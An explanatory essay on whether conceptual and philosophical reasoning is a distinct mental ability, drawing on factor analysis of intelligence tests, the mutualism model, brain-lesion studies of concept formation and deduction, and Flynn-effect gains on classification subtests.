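# Is conceptual and philosophical reasoning a separate mental ability?

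## What it would mean for conceptual reasoning to be a separate ability

Conceptual reasoning is reasoning about questions that have no accessible answer key and no agreed method, where people can make progress only by weighing arguments. Philosophy is the standard example, but people also reason this way when they argue about what a law ought to mean or whether a policy is fair. Psychologists have known since the start of the twentieth century that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and many attribute this to general intelligence. Skill at conceptual reasoning may therefore be just general intelligence applied to an unusual kind of question, or it may be a separate ability.

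A child looks at a jar of buttons and a heap left out of it, and works out that the jar holds the buttons with four holes, whatever their colour. This is concept formation, finding the rule or category that groups a set of items. A second example is the question of what lies north of the North Pole, which dissolves once someone sees that "north" means towards the Pole. In a third, a student reads this argument: if physical law fixes everything people do, nobody could ever have acted otherwise; nobody deserves blame for what they could not have avoided; so if physical law fixes everything people do, nobody deserves blame. To decide whether to believe the second premise, the student might consider a man who has promised to be elsewhere but stays in a room chatting with a friend, unaware that the door is locked. He could not have left, but he still seems to be at fault. The student has to judge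 whether this case refutes the premise or only shows that it needs better wording.

People group these tasks together because they all depend on how words and categories divide things up, outside facts hardly help with any of them, and philosophers do all of them professionally. The tasks differ, however, in whether their answers can be checked. The button puzzle has a right answer that anyone can check. The question about the Pole can be checked in a looser sense, since an explanation either removes the puzzle or doesn't. The argument about blame can't be checked in either way, and competent people have disagreed about it for centuries. Strictly, only the argument about blame calls for conceptual reasoning as defined above, so showing that sorting buttons is ordinary intelligence would not yet show anything about judging arguments.

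An ability is separate if general ability, knowledge and measurement error do not fully explain why people, or AI systems, differ in it. It can still be related to general ability, as almost all mental abilities are.

### The general factor

The English psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that children's results in seemingly unrelated school subjects were all positively correlated. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. The table shows some results from a Scottish sample who took an edition of the Wechsler scale, a standard adult intelligence test. In Vocabulary, people give the meanings of words; in Similarities, they say how two things are alike; in Block design, they copy a pattern with coloured blocks; and in Object assembly, they complete jigsaws. A correlation of 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect one.

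| | Vocabulary | Similarities | Block design | Object assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | – | | | |
| Similarities | 0.67 | – | | |
| Block design | 0.45 | 0.46 | – | |
| Object assembly | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.58 | – |
| Loading on g | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

Factor analysis is a method for finding a few unobserved variables that would reproduce a table like this one. The simplest version has a single variable, the general factor or g. Each person has some standing on g, each test has a loading (its correlation with g), and whatever is left of a score belongs to that test alone. The predicted correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. For Vocabulary and Similarities this gives 0.83 × 0.80 = 0.66, almost exactly the observed 0.67. (The loadings come from all eleven tests in the battery, not just these four.)

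For Block design and Object assembly, the same calculation gives 0.39, but the observed correlation is 0.58. For Vocabulary and Block design, it gives 0.58, but the observed correlation is 0.45. So one factor is not enough. Spearman worked out a check for this. If four tests share only g, multiplying the correlations gives the same result however the tests are paired. Pairing verbal with verbal and spatial with spatial gives 0.67 × 0.58 = 0.39, while pairing Vocabulary with Block design and Similarities with Object assembly gives 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18. The two spatial tests share something beyond g, and psychologists use evidence of this kind to count visual processing as a separate ability. Tests of conceptual reasoning would likewise have to correlate with each other more strongly than g alone predicts.

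In human samples, g typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent of the differences in scores across a battery. For a single test, the share is the square of the test's loading on g. Similarities, the closest of these four tests to a measure of concept formation, has a loading of 0.8, so g accounts for 64 per cent of the differences in its scores. Some of the remaining 36 per cent is chance, and the rest may not all have to do with concepts.

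### Where it might sit among known abilities

The most widely used classification of mental abilities is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. It puts g at the top and broad abilities below it, such as visual processing, working memory, comprehension-knowledge and fluid reasoning. Comprehension-knowledge is what a person has learned from their culture and can use. Fluid reasoning is solving new problems that learned knowledge does not settle, such as matrix puzzles, where one picks the shape that completes a pattern. *General Ability Level Moderates Cognitive–Achievement Relations for Mathematics* lists about eight broad abilities, while *Cognitive–Mathematics Relations* lists 17. At the bottom of the model are narrow abilities, of which researchers have identified more than 80. *Intelligence across humans and machines*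 lists induction, general sequential reasoning and quantitative reasoning as the narrow abilities under fluid reasoning.

Concept formation, as in the button jar example, is a form of induction, so it already has a place in the existing classification of mental abilities. Following premises to a conclusion belongs under sequential reasoning. Judging whether to believe a premise, and how much a strange counterexample should count against it, has no obvious place, which might be because nobody has included a good test of it in a test battery.

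Researchers used to treat long-term retrieval as one broad ability, then split it into learning efficiency and retrieval fluency when new evidence came in, so the model could also add a new ability. But a familiar name isn't enough for inclusion. Attention, for example, is not a broad ability in the model. *How do we measure attention?* explains that it appears under fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed, which suggests that it is a property of many subsystems rather than a single function. Conceptual reasoning could well turn out to be similar, a real activity with a useful name that combines fluid reasoning, verbal knowledge and patience in proportions that vary from one problem to the next.

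The model's tidy structure also obscures a disagreement between Horn and Carroll about g. In *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years*, McGrew (2023) recalls that the joint name began in 1999 as a convenience for test developers, and that both men were unhappy with the impression that they agreed. Horn thought g was a statistical abstraction with no counterpart in the brain, while Carroll thought it might reflect something biological, though he conceded that it could be a "mathematical artifact". McGrew therefore distinguishes between psychometric g, the calculated factor, and theoretical g, the still unidentified brain mechanism supposed to produce it.

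### Correlations without a single cause

The distinction matters because a general factor can appear where no general ability exists. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) compares temperature with an economic index. If readings from mediocre thermometers in many places are factor analysed, the factor is temperature, which causes the readings. An economic index also summarises many correlated figures, but it causes none of them. The question is whether g, the general factor in intelligence tests, causes test scores or only summarises them.

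Their own answer, mutualism, borrows an equation from ecology. Each ability grows towards a limit and gets some help from the others on the way:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of one ability, aᵢ its rate of growth, Kᵢ its limit and Mᵢⱼ how much ability j contributes to its growth; the sum runs over all the other abilities. For example, a larger vocabulary helps a child reason, and better reasoning helps the child learn words. Van der Maas and colleagues let the limits vary independently, so the model has no common source of talent, yet the adult abilities are still positively correlated. When all the Mᵢⱼ are equal, the model implies the same pattern of correlations as a single factor with equal loadings, so factor analysis of adult scores could not tell the two apart.

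Data on how abilities grow might help distinguish mutualism, in which abilities help each other develop, from a g model, in which one general ability underlies them all. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* reports on 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. People who started with better vocabularies gained more in matrix reasoning, and those who started with better reasoning gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes better than a g model did. The study covers one cohort, two abilities and a short interval, so it provides only some support for mutualism.

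Process overlap theory, from the psychologists Kovacs and Conway, explains the same correlations differently. As *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes it, each test item draws on several mental processes, some general and some tied to a domain, and no process is common to all items on all tests. Scores correlate because different items draw on some of the same processes.

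If either theory is right, "general intelligence applied to philosophy" is not a very good description of conceptual reasoning, because general intelligence is not a single thing that can be applied. One can still ask whether conceptual reasoning needs a process that other tests don't measure, or only a mixture of processes that they do.

Researchers have also run this kind of analysis on AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found a general factor that accounted for 66 per cent of the variance, more than g does in people. They declined to call it general intelligence, partly because they would expect that to show in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), Krakauer found a general factor that accounted for 90 per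 cent across five benchmarks and 19 models. AI could still have separate abilities, because much of that figure may come from comparing models of different ages. Later models beat earlier ones at nearly everything, so any two benchmarks will correlate in a sample that runs from weak old systems to strong new ones. Krakauer adds that models learn from overlapping text and that developers work towards known benchmarks. On a smaller set of four benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 92 per cent among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, and 64 per cent among four models from September 2024 onwards. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to prove that AI abilities are becoming more separate.

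### Why a noisy test looks separate

A bad test correlates poorly with everything, and it is easy to mistake this for independence. The reliability of a test is the share of the differences in its scores that reflects real differences between people and not luck. Spearman devised a correction that estimates what the correlation would be if both tests were perfectly reliable:

true r = observed r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

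Suppose a test of argument-judging correlates 0.50 with an IQ test, and the two have reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.80. Correcting for measurement error gives a true correlation of 0.50 / √(0.70 × 0.80), or about 0.67. This raises the variance the tests appear to share from 25 to 45 per cent, which weakens the case that they measure separate abilities.

Short tests lower observed correlations even more, because they are usually less reliable. Suppose a five-question quiz on concepts measures exactly what an IQ test measures, so that the true correlation is 1. If the quiz has a reliability of 0.40 and the IQ test 0.90, the observed correlation will be about √0.36 = 0.60. A researcher who overlooked the quiz's low reliability could mistake this for evidence of a separate ability. If the quiz is lengthened to twenty questions of the same quality, the standard formula for longer tests puts its reliability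 at 4 × 0.40 / (1 + 3 × 0.40) = 0.73. The observed correlation with the IQ test then rises to 0.81, although only the number of questions has changed.

If researchers underestimate the tests' reliabilities, the correction raises the correlation too much, sometimes to impossible values above 1. It also doesn't account for a narrow sample. Among people with similar general ability, such as students a university selected for high scores, g varies little. This lowers its correlation with any test, so the test looks more independent than it would in the whole population.

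### Four kinds of evidence

The most direct evidence would be a distinct factor. Researchers would give people several tests of conceptual reasoning along with a normal battery of ability tests, and see whether the conceptual tests correlate with each other more than g and the known broad abilities predict, as the two spatial tests did above. They would need several tests because a single test can't distinguish a new ability from a quirk of that test. The tests should also differ in format, because if they all have people rate arguments on a ten-point scale, a factor may only reflect how people use such scales. Even a clear factor would not show what caused it, for the reasons given in the discussion of mutualism.

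Incremental validity is a more practical standard. A new test meets it if adding that test to existing ones improves the prediction of some outcome, such as grades in a philosophy seminar. Employers and universities rightly care about this, but a test can meet this standard without measuring a separate ability. Suppose general ability correlates 0.60 with seminar grades. An IQ test with a reliability of 0.70 will then account for about 25 per cent of the variation in grades. Adding a second, equally noisy test that measures only general ability will raise this to about 30 per cent, because the two tests together measure general ability more accurately than one. To rule this out, researchers have to allow for error in the IQ test as well as in the new one.

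Selective change is another possible sign of a separate ability. A course might raise scores on judging arguments but not on matrix puzzles, or scores on one kind of task might rise over the decades while others stay the same. Either would show that the scores can move independently. But nearly all training has selective effects. Van der Maas and colleagues note that transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that were not trained, is often weak and confined to related abilities, and that training can seriously bias a measurement of intelligence. People who practise crosswords get better at crosswords, but few would conclude that there is a separate crossword ability. A selective gain is stronger evidence if it extends to new kinds of argument in an unfamiliar subject, where remembered tricks don't help.

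Brain injury can provide a dissociation, in which a patient loses one ability but keeps another. A single patient is limited evidence that the abilities are separate, because a general decline will show first on the harder task, so neuropsychologists look for a second patient with the opposite pattern. Even famous cases are disputed. Surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of the brain of a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy, and he could no longer form new memories of facts or events. Yet over ten trials he improved at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, and psychologists concluded that motor skill does not need memory for facts. The philosopher Carlotta Pavese objects in *Intelligence Socialism* that somebody had to remind H.M. at every trial what a pen and a mirror were before he could start, and that the task therefore needed memory for facts as well as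 motor skill.

A dissociation after brain injury shows that a task requires some mechanism, but not that healthy people differ much in that mechanism or that such differences would appear as a separate factor in test scores. Van der Maas and colleagues illustrate the general point with arithmetic: one could know perfectly how people solve sums without knowing why some people solve them better. Different kinds of evidence can therefore support different conclusions without any of them being wrong, so anyone claiming that an ability is separate should specify in which sense.

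### Willingness, knowledge and the missing answer key

Even if scores on a test of argument-judging are partly independent of g after accounting for noise, the test might not be measuring an ability. Some people can find the weak premise in an argument but seldom look for it, or look only when they dislike the conclusion. They lack a thinking disposition, which is a habit or willingness to think in a certain way. One way to check is to tell all the test-takers to look for flaws, or pay them for each one they find. If the gap between good and bad scorers closes, they differed mostly in willingness.

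Knowledge is harder to control for. A student who already knows the example of the man in the locked room will quickly see what is wrong with the premise about blame, and will seem better at reasoning than a student who has to invent the example. Under the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the first student would be using knowledge and the second fluid reasoning, but their answers may be word for word the same. The problem is acute with language models because they have been trained on a great deal of philosophy. This is a reason to take seriously Ilić and Gignac's suggestion, as Krakauer reports it, that benchmark scores show achievement, which resembles a person's learned knowledge, and give little evidence of fluid intelligence. Their benchmarks and models are now old, but it is still difficult to tell recall from reasoning.

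Most tests use questions with correct answers, such as matrix puzzles, so anyone can mark them. Answers about free will can't be marked that way, so the tester has to find a substitute, and every substitute changes what the test measures. The tester can mark only whether the conclusion follows from the premises, but this leaves out the judgement about premises that made the task interesting. Another option is to check whether a person's answers are consistent with each other, though consistent answers can still be foolish. A third is to ask experts to rate the reasoning, as was done for LMCA, a recent set of arguments for testing AI models.

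Expert ratings can make conceptual reasoning look more separate from general ability than it is, in two ways. Where experts disagree, their ratings are noisy, and noisy scores correlate weakly with IQ for the reason given above. The correction can deal with that. Where experts agree because they share a training and a taste, their ratings will be highly reliable, and the correction won't remove the effect of the shared taste. Students who have learned the style these experts favour will score well on every such test, whatever their general ability, and their scores will produce what looks like a separate factor. Using raters from rival schools of thought, and having them mark the quality of an argument apart from whether they accept its conclusion, solves this only partly, because philosophers also disagree about what makes an argument good.

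Pavese raises a different doubt, about the word "intelligence". She thinks most psychologists assume that intellectual skills such as mathematics and chess have a special connection to intelligence that carpentry and football lack. She argues that all skilled behaviour is intelligent because it is directed at goals, adjusts to new circumstances and improves with experience, features that many cognitive scientists and philosophers treat as sufficient for intelligent behaviour. She then infers that the mental processes behind these similar behaviours are also similar. This step is weaker, since similar behaviours can have different causes, and she acknowledges that her case is inductive and not conclusive. She answers the objection that she is merely broadening the word's meaning by arguing that the broader meaning picks out a more natural kind of thing.

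Pavese holds that philosophy is a skill that aims at truth or knowledge. She does not rank it above other skills for being abstract, because abstraction often simplifies a problem, and grasping a concrete situation in all its detail can be harder. On her view, philosophy is both a skill of its own and an exercise of intelligence, as carpentry is. This changes the original question, because being a separate skill no longer rules out being intelligence at work. Pavese does not deny that general intelligence exists, and she leaves room for one that every skill draws on equally. Her argument also doesn't bear on whether the people who judge arguments well are the same people who do well on matrix puzzles, which is a question about test scores.

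## Concept-formation tests and what brain injury does to them

Since the 1920s, psychologists have tested concept formation mostly by asking people to sort things. These tasks might show whether finding a rule is a separate ability, but they can't settle whether judging arguments is. Some patients with brain injuries failed sorting tests while scoring normally on intelligence tests, which once seemed to show that finding a rule was a separate ability.

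### Sorting blocks, objects and cards

In chapter 5 of *Thinking and Speech*, the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky objects to the usual way of studying concepts, which was to ask people for definitions, because a definition shows only the finished concept and not how the person formed it. *On the methods of investigating concepts* (1930), by his colleague Leonid Sakharov, describes a method in which people form a new concept during the test. Eugenia Hanfmann and Jacob Kasanin later adapted this method in the United States.

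Their set has 22 wooden blocks in five colours, six shapes, two heights and two widths. Each has a nonsense word on its underside, LAG, BIK, MUR or CEV, and the person has to work out which blocks share a name. Suppose the examiner turns over a tall, wide yellow triangle marked LAG and asks for the other LAG blocks. A typical attempt might go like this:

1. The person collects the yellow blocks. The examiner turns over one that is flat and narrow, and it reads CEV. Two yellow blocks have different names, so colour does not settle the name.
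2. The person tries triangles. The examiner turns over a tall, narrow triangle, which reads MUR, so shape does not settle it either.
3. LAG and MUR are both tall, but LAG is wide and MUR is narrow. The person guesses that LAG means wide.
4. The examiner turns over a wide, flat block, which reads BIK. LAG must therefore mean both tall and wide, and the other three names fit the other three combinations of height and width.

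People notice the colours and shapes first, but neither matters. *Exploring 'cev', 'bik', 'mur', and 'lag' in the New Millennium* repeated the procedure with 60 people, from three-year-olds to adults, and found that performance improved with age much as Vygotsky had described. Since most mental abilities improve during childhood, this is only weak evidence about whether concept formation is separate from them.

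In 1941 the neurologist Kurt Goldstein, who had treated soldiers with head wounds after the First World War, and Martin Scheerer published a set of tests for brain-injured patients. In one test, the patient sorts circles, squares and triangles of several colours into groups, then sorts them again in a different way. Some patients sorted by colour and then could not see that they could also sort by shape. In another test, patients group everyday objects and explain why they belong together. A patient might put a hammer with a nail because one hits the other, but not see that a hammer and a saw are both tools.

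Goldstein and Scheerer concluded that these patients had lost the "abstract attitude", the capacity to step back from an immediate impression, see a thing as an example of a kind, and switch between ways of grouping. They saw it as a way of approaching the world that a patient either could or could not adopt, and they paid as much attention to the kind of mistake a patient made as to the score. If they were right, brain injury could remove conceptual thought as a whole and leave many other abilities intact.

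The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, introduced in 1948, made this kind of sorting easy to score. The cards differ in colour, shape and number of items. The person sorts them by trial and error and is told only whether each choice was right. The sorting rule changes once they have found it. Doctors came to use the test widely to look for signs of damage to the frontal lobes, the front part of the brain. They usually described it as a test of executive functions, the processes that organise and control other thinking.

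The Woodcock-Johnson, a general battery of ability tests, includes one called Concept Formation. According to Riverside Insights' *WJ IV Test Descriptions Cognitive*, it requires people to identify, categorise and determine rules. A typical puzzle shows some drawings inside a box and others outside it. If a large red circle and a large yellow square are inside, while a small red circle and a small yellow square are outside, the rule is "large". Harder puzzles need rules with two parts, such as "red and small".

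### Where the tests fall in factor analyses

In the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, the Concept Formation test counts as a measure of induction, a narrow ability within fluid reasoning. The research organisation MITRE (2021), which built its own tests of inductive reasoning for high-ability adults, calls induction the core component of fluid reasoning. So concept formation, at least as this test measures it, is close to the centre of what psychologists already measure as fluid reasoning.

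This classification is not entirely independent evidence. Kevin McGrew helped build the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, is an author of the battery, and co-wrote the summary of its development and validation with LaForte and Schrank. People who design a test to measure induction will tend to produce one that correlates with other induction tests. Still, the scores could have failed to fit the classification, and scores from a test of a quite different ability probably would have.

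The abilities a test measures also depend on its material. In the current edition's Verbal Analogies test, the person completes a comparison such as "A is to B as C is to …". Riverside Insights lists this test under both fluid reasoning and comprehension-knowledge, because the person has to know the words as well as find the relation between them. A test about philosophical concepts would presumably draw on knowledge even more.

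### Card sorting and fluid intelligence after frontal damage

Patients with frontal damage can fail sorting tests and still have a normal IQ, which is puzzling if sorting is mostly fluid reasoning. *Binet's Error* describes an explanation from the neuroscientist John Duncan, who pointed out that intelligence tests measure both fluid and learned ability. A patient who still knows what words mean can keep a respectable total score despite having become much worse at solving new problems. Goldstein's patients might therefore have lost fluid intelligence, and "the abstract attitude" might be another name for it.

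Duncan and his colleagues tested this idea directly in *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010). They studied 44 patients from Cambridge and Buenos Aires, most of whom had had a stroke or surgery to remove a tumour, and 33 healthy controls of similar age. Reading tests suggested that both groups had an average IQ of about 110 before any injury. Everyone took the Culture Fair test, which measures fluid intelligence with puzzles about geometrical figures. They also took a card-sorting test and a verbal fluency test, in which people list as many words as they can that begin with a given letter.

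The patients averaged 91 on the Culture Fair and the controls 104, and the patients made more card-sorting errors, 12.9 against 8.0. After adjusting for Culture Fair scores, the researchers found no significant difference in errors between the groups. The gap in Culture Fair scores can account for most of the extra errors, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. Across the whole sample, each point lower on the Culture Fair goes with about a third of an extra error, so a gap of 13 points predicts about 4.3 extra errors, compared with the actual 4.9.

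The case is weaker for verbal fluency. The patients produced eight fewer words than the controls, and the same calculation accounts for about five of those eight. Roca and colleagues treat the remaining difference as explained because it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), but a three-word gap in a sample of this size could well be real. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* found that frontal patients were still clearly worse at verbal fluency after the same kind of adjustment. But listing words that begin with F has little to do with forming concepts, so the card-sorting result matters more here.

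In a second experiment, 21 of the patients and 25 new controls took 12 more tests. The table shows the six on which the patients did significantly worse, along with the two from the first experiment.

| Test and score | Patients | Controls | Gap after adjusting for fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | Not significant |
| Verbal fluency (words) | 34.1 | 42.1 | Not significant |
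| Iowa Gambling (safe minus risky choices) | −1.2 | 13.8 | Not significant |
| Proverbs (out of 3) | 1.8 | 2.7 | Remains |
| Hayling (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Remains |
| Go–no go (out of 3) | 2.5 | 2.9 | Remains |
| Hotel (seconds from ideal timing) | 585 | 319 | Remains |
| Faux Pas (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Remains |

In the Proverbs test, people explain what a saying means. In the Hayling test, they finish a sentence with an unrelated word. In Go–no go, they tap the table when the examiner taps once and do nothing when the examiner taps twice. In the Hotel task, they have 15 minutes to try all five of a hotel's office jobs. In the Faux Pas test, they decide whether someone in a story has unintentionally said something hurtful.

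These results divide the abstract attitude into two parts. The ability to find and change a sorting rule declined along with fluid intelligence, while the ability to explain an abstract meaning seemed to decline more than the drop in fluid intelligence could account for. But performance also declined more than expected on two tasks that have little to do with concepts, tapping a table and dividing up 15 minutes.

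Roca and colleagues suggest that the five remaining tests might all require people to switch from one context or point of view to another. Some evidence supports a shared cause, since patients with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe did worse across the five tests than their fluid intelligence predicted. But the tests were only weakly related to each other. Among the patients, the typical correlation between any two scores was only 0.14 after adjusting for fluid intelligence.

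A later study from Duncan's group favours a different explanation. Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022), in *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, gave 32 patients three tests: a shorter Hotel task, a test of decisions in everyday situations, and a test of switching between tasks after a delay. Fluid intelligence again did not explain why the patients did worse than controls, but the three deficits were not strongly correlated and came from damage in many places. Smith and colleagues suggest that complicated tasks have many parts, so an injury can disrupt them in many ways. On this view, a deficit that fluid intelligence does not explain may not reflect the loss of any particular ability.

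### Analogy and deduction after frontal damage

Card sorting tests only a small part of reasoning. *A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (Mole, Ruffle and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study from University College London, with 247 patients who had damage on one side of the brain and 81 healthy controls. In its analogy test, people chose which set of coloured numbers followed the same abstract rule as an example. For instance, the sequence 5, 6, 7 matches 1, 2, 3 better than 6, 5, 7 does, because its numbers also rise. In harder questions, the rule carried over from one feature to another, such as from colour to size.

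In the deduction test, participants judged whether a conclusion followed from two premises. For example, if Lucy is braver than Samantha, who in turn is braver than Rebecca, it follows that Lucy is also braver than Rebecca. But if Chris gets better grades than both Helen and Dorothy, nothing follows about whether Helen or Dorothy gets better grades. The correct answer to such indeterminate questions is that the conclusion can't be determined from the premises.

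| Average per cent correct | Controls | Left frontal damage | Right frontal damage | Damage further back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 79 | 73 | 63 | 77 |
| Deductions with a definite answer | 85 | 79 | 75 | 82 |
| Indeterminate deductions | 76 | 66 | 48 | 71 |

Patients with right frontal damage did worst on analogies and on indeterminate deductions, where they scored about as well as if they had guessed. Only six questions were indeterminate, so these averages are rough. Mole and colleagues suggest that both tasks require people to keep several unfamiliar relations in mind at once.

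They also mapped the damage that went with low scores, and found that the right frontal areas important for the two new tests were very similar to those for Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence. This similarity would be expected if analogy, deduction and matrix puzzles all use fluid reasoning. It doesn't prove that they do, because two processes can occupy neighbouring tissue, and the comparisons between groups adjusted for age but not for scores on Raven's matrices.

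Mole and colleagues argue that right frontal patients were not simply doing worse on whatever is hardest, because they trailed left frontal patients on the easier analogies as well as the harder ones. But a general loss of ability would also lower scores on both. Their better evidence is that the left frontal patients did worse than the right frontal patients on verbal fluency and on the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. A general loss of ability cannot explain why each group did worse than the other on some tests. So reasoning does separate from some other frontal abilities, but in this study its different forms mostly stay together with fluid intelligence.

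### Formal reasoning, language and mental effort

Reasoning about concepts might be a use of language, since philosophers argue in words. Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT has tested whether formal reasoning depends on language. In *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought is not natural language* (2026), Kean, Fung and colleagues report on two patients, S.A. and G.S., whose strokes or infections had destroyed much of the brain's language areas. Neither could reliably tell who did what to whom in a sentence like "The diver splashed the dolphin". But both could work out hidden rules that changed one list of numbers into another, such as [5, 7] into [7, 5, 7]. S.A. found 19 of 25 rules and G.S. 39 of 40, about as well as healthy people. Both also scored well above average for their age on matrix puzzles.

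Task difficulty is unlikely to explain this single dissociation, because a general decline should affect the number rules before a five-word sentence, and these patients showed the opposite. The London patients with frontal damage showed the reverse dissociation. They named objects and understood grammar about as well as controls but reasoned worse. Although the two studies used different tests, together they are good evidence that language and this kind of reasoning need different parts of the brain. Both studies involved adults who had already learned to reason, and Kean and colleagues leave open how much language helps children learn to reason.

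The group also scanned healthy adults with fMRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity. Each comparison of harder and easier versions of a task included 17 to 23 people. Finding number rules and solving harder matrices both raised activity in the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of demanding tasks and that many researchers link to fluid intelligence. Language areas responded little or not at all to the extra reasoning.

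Syllogisms gave a different result. An easy one was "If the block is large, it is not yellow; the block is large; so it is not yellow." A harder one had the same first premise but continued "the block is yellow; so it is not large." People were slower and less accurate on the harder kind, but the extra activity was in frontal and parietal areas other than the multiple-demand and language networks. The group's preprint, *A human brain network specialized for abstract formal reasoning*, reports a set of frontal areas for such reasoning that is distinct from both networks.

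This is the best evidence in the brain research for a reasoning process outside fluid intelligence, but it seems to conflict with the London finding that deduction and Raven's matrices depend on similar areas. This may be partly because the London questions were about relations such as "braver than", while the MIT ones were about "if" and "then". The methods also differ, since a scan shows where activity rises, while damage shows which areas a person needs. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combined 38 brain-imaging articles in *Deductive-reasoning brain networks* (2020) and found mainly left-sided activity during deduction, whereas the London patients had the most trouble after damage on the right.

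Researchers can also use magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt part of a healthy brain. *Dissociating Language and Thought in Human Reasoning* reports that disrupting a language area impaired reasoning about sentence structure but did not impair deduction. Disrupting a frontal area linked to logic lowered deduction scores, but the drop was not statistically significant, so that half of the double dissociation is still uncertain.

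A separate brain network for deduction would not show that people good at syllogisms are a different group from people good at matrices. Deduction is also very different from conceptual reasoning. Some of the MIT syllogisms used invented words, as in "If the tep is ag", which is possible because validity depends only on form. In an argument about blame, the hard part is usually deciding whether to believe a premise, and nobody can decide that when the premise is made of invented words.

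### Explaining a proverb

Of these tests, Proverbs comes closest to measuring whether people can explain what something means. A good explanation of "Don't count your chickens before they hatch" gives the general point, that people shouldn't rely on something they don't have yet, without mentioning chickens. The extra loss that Roca and colleagues found on this test would support Goldstein if it were a loss of abstract thought.

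The gap is based on three proverbs and 15 of the 21 patients. An adequate explanation scored one point and a correct example half a point. A patient who understood every proverb but answered with examples, such as someone spending a bonus before it arrived, would score 1.5, below the patients' average of 1.8. Some of the gap might therefore come from how people chose to answer.

The controls averaged 2.7 out of 3 on the proverbs, so many of them must have had full marks. That is evidence against the proverbs being too hard, but it could also distort the adjustment for fluid intelligence. If nearly everyone above a certain level of fluid intelligence gets full marks, proverb scores will hardly rise with intelligence among the controls, though they might fall steeply among people below that level. An adjustment that assumes a straight-line relationship would then remove too little of the patients'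 deficit. The Culture Fair is also an imperfect measure of fluid intelligence, so adjusting for it would also remove too little of the deficit, although it was good enough to account for nearly all of the card-sorting gap.

Language and culture are a further difficulty. In the second experiment, 15 patients came from Cambridge and six from Buenos Aires, compared with seven and 18 of the controls. A larger share of the patients than of the controls therefore probably heard the proverbs in English, and the three English proverbs may not be as familiar as the three Spanish ones. Someone who learned a proverb's meaning at school can recall it, while someone who has never heard it has to work it out, which takes a good command of figurative language. The aphasic patients' success with number rules doesn't rule out an effect of language on the proverb test, because proverbs can't be presented without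 words.

People also use proverbs for a reason, and to explain the one about chickens, it helps to imagine a speaker who wants to warn somebody. The patients had an extra loss on the Faux Pas test as well, which requires them to see what a speaker did not know and how a listener felt. They did not do significantly worse than controls at judging feelings from photographs of eyes, so they had not lost social understanding in general.

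Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same patients unfamiliar proverbs, figurative sentences that contain no advice, and stories about what speakers intend, with enough items of each kind for healthy controls' scores to vary. If patients did worse than controls only when they had to state a general principle, even when the controls had equal fluid intelligence and vocabulary, Goldstein's idea would have much stronger support than three proverbs can provide.

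## The twentieth-century rise in abstract classification scores

Goldstein believed that brain injury could destroy the capacity to see a thing as an example of a kind. Over the twentieth century, ordinary children got much better at a very similar skill, saying what two things have in common, while their vocabulary and arithmetic hardly improved. A skill that can improve so much more than the skills it usually correlates with may be a separate ability.

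This rise is part of the Flynn effect, the increase in IQ scores from one generation to the next, named after James Flynn. *One Century of Global IQ Gains* combined 271 samples from 31 countries, almost four million people in all, and found that scores rose by about 0.28 points a year between 1909 and 2013. The rate was 0.41 points a year on tests of fluid reasoning and 0.21 on tests of learned knowledge.

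Publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they release a new edition of an IQ test, so ordinary scores don't show the rise. To measure it, researchers give the same children an old edition and a new one. If the children average 100 on the new test and 108 on the old, children now score 8 points higher on average than children did when the old edition came out.

### The gains on each subtest

Flynn's lecture on what the rise means, *Beyond the Flynn Effect*, reports how much American children gained on the WISC, the children's version of the Wechsler scale. The table shows these gains in IQ points. Fifteen points is one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores spread.

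| Subtest | What the child does | 1947–72 | 1972–89 | 1989–2002 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities | Says how two things are alike | 13.9 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 23.9 |
| Picture Arrangement | Orders pictures to tell a story | 4.7 | 9.5 | 7.4 (est.) | 21.5 (est.) |
| Coding | Copies symbols from a key at speed | 11.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 18.0 |
| Object Assembly | Completes jigsaws | 6.7 | 6.0 | 4.7 (est.) | 17.4 (est.) |
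| Block Design | Copies patterns with blocks | 6.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 15.9 |
| Picture Completion | Finds what is missing from a picture | 3.7 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 11.7 |
| Comprehension | Explains everyday rules and choices | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 11.0 |
| Vocabulary | Gives the meanings of words | 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 4.4 |
| Arithmetic | Solves sums put in words | 1.8 | 1.5 | −1.0 | 2.3 |
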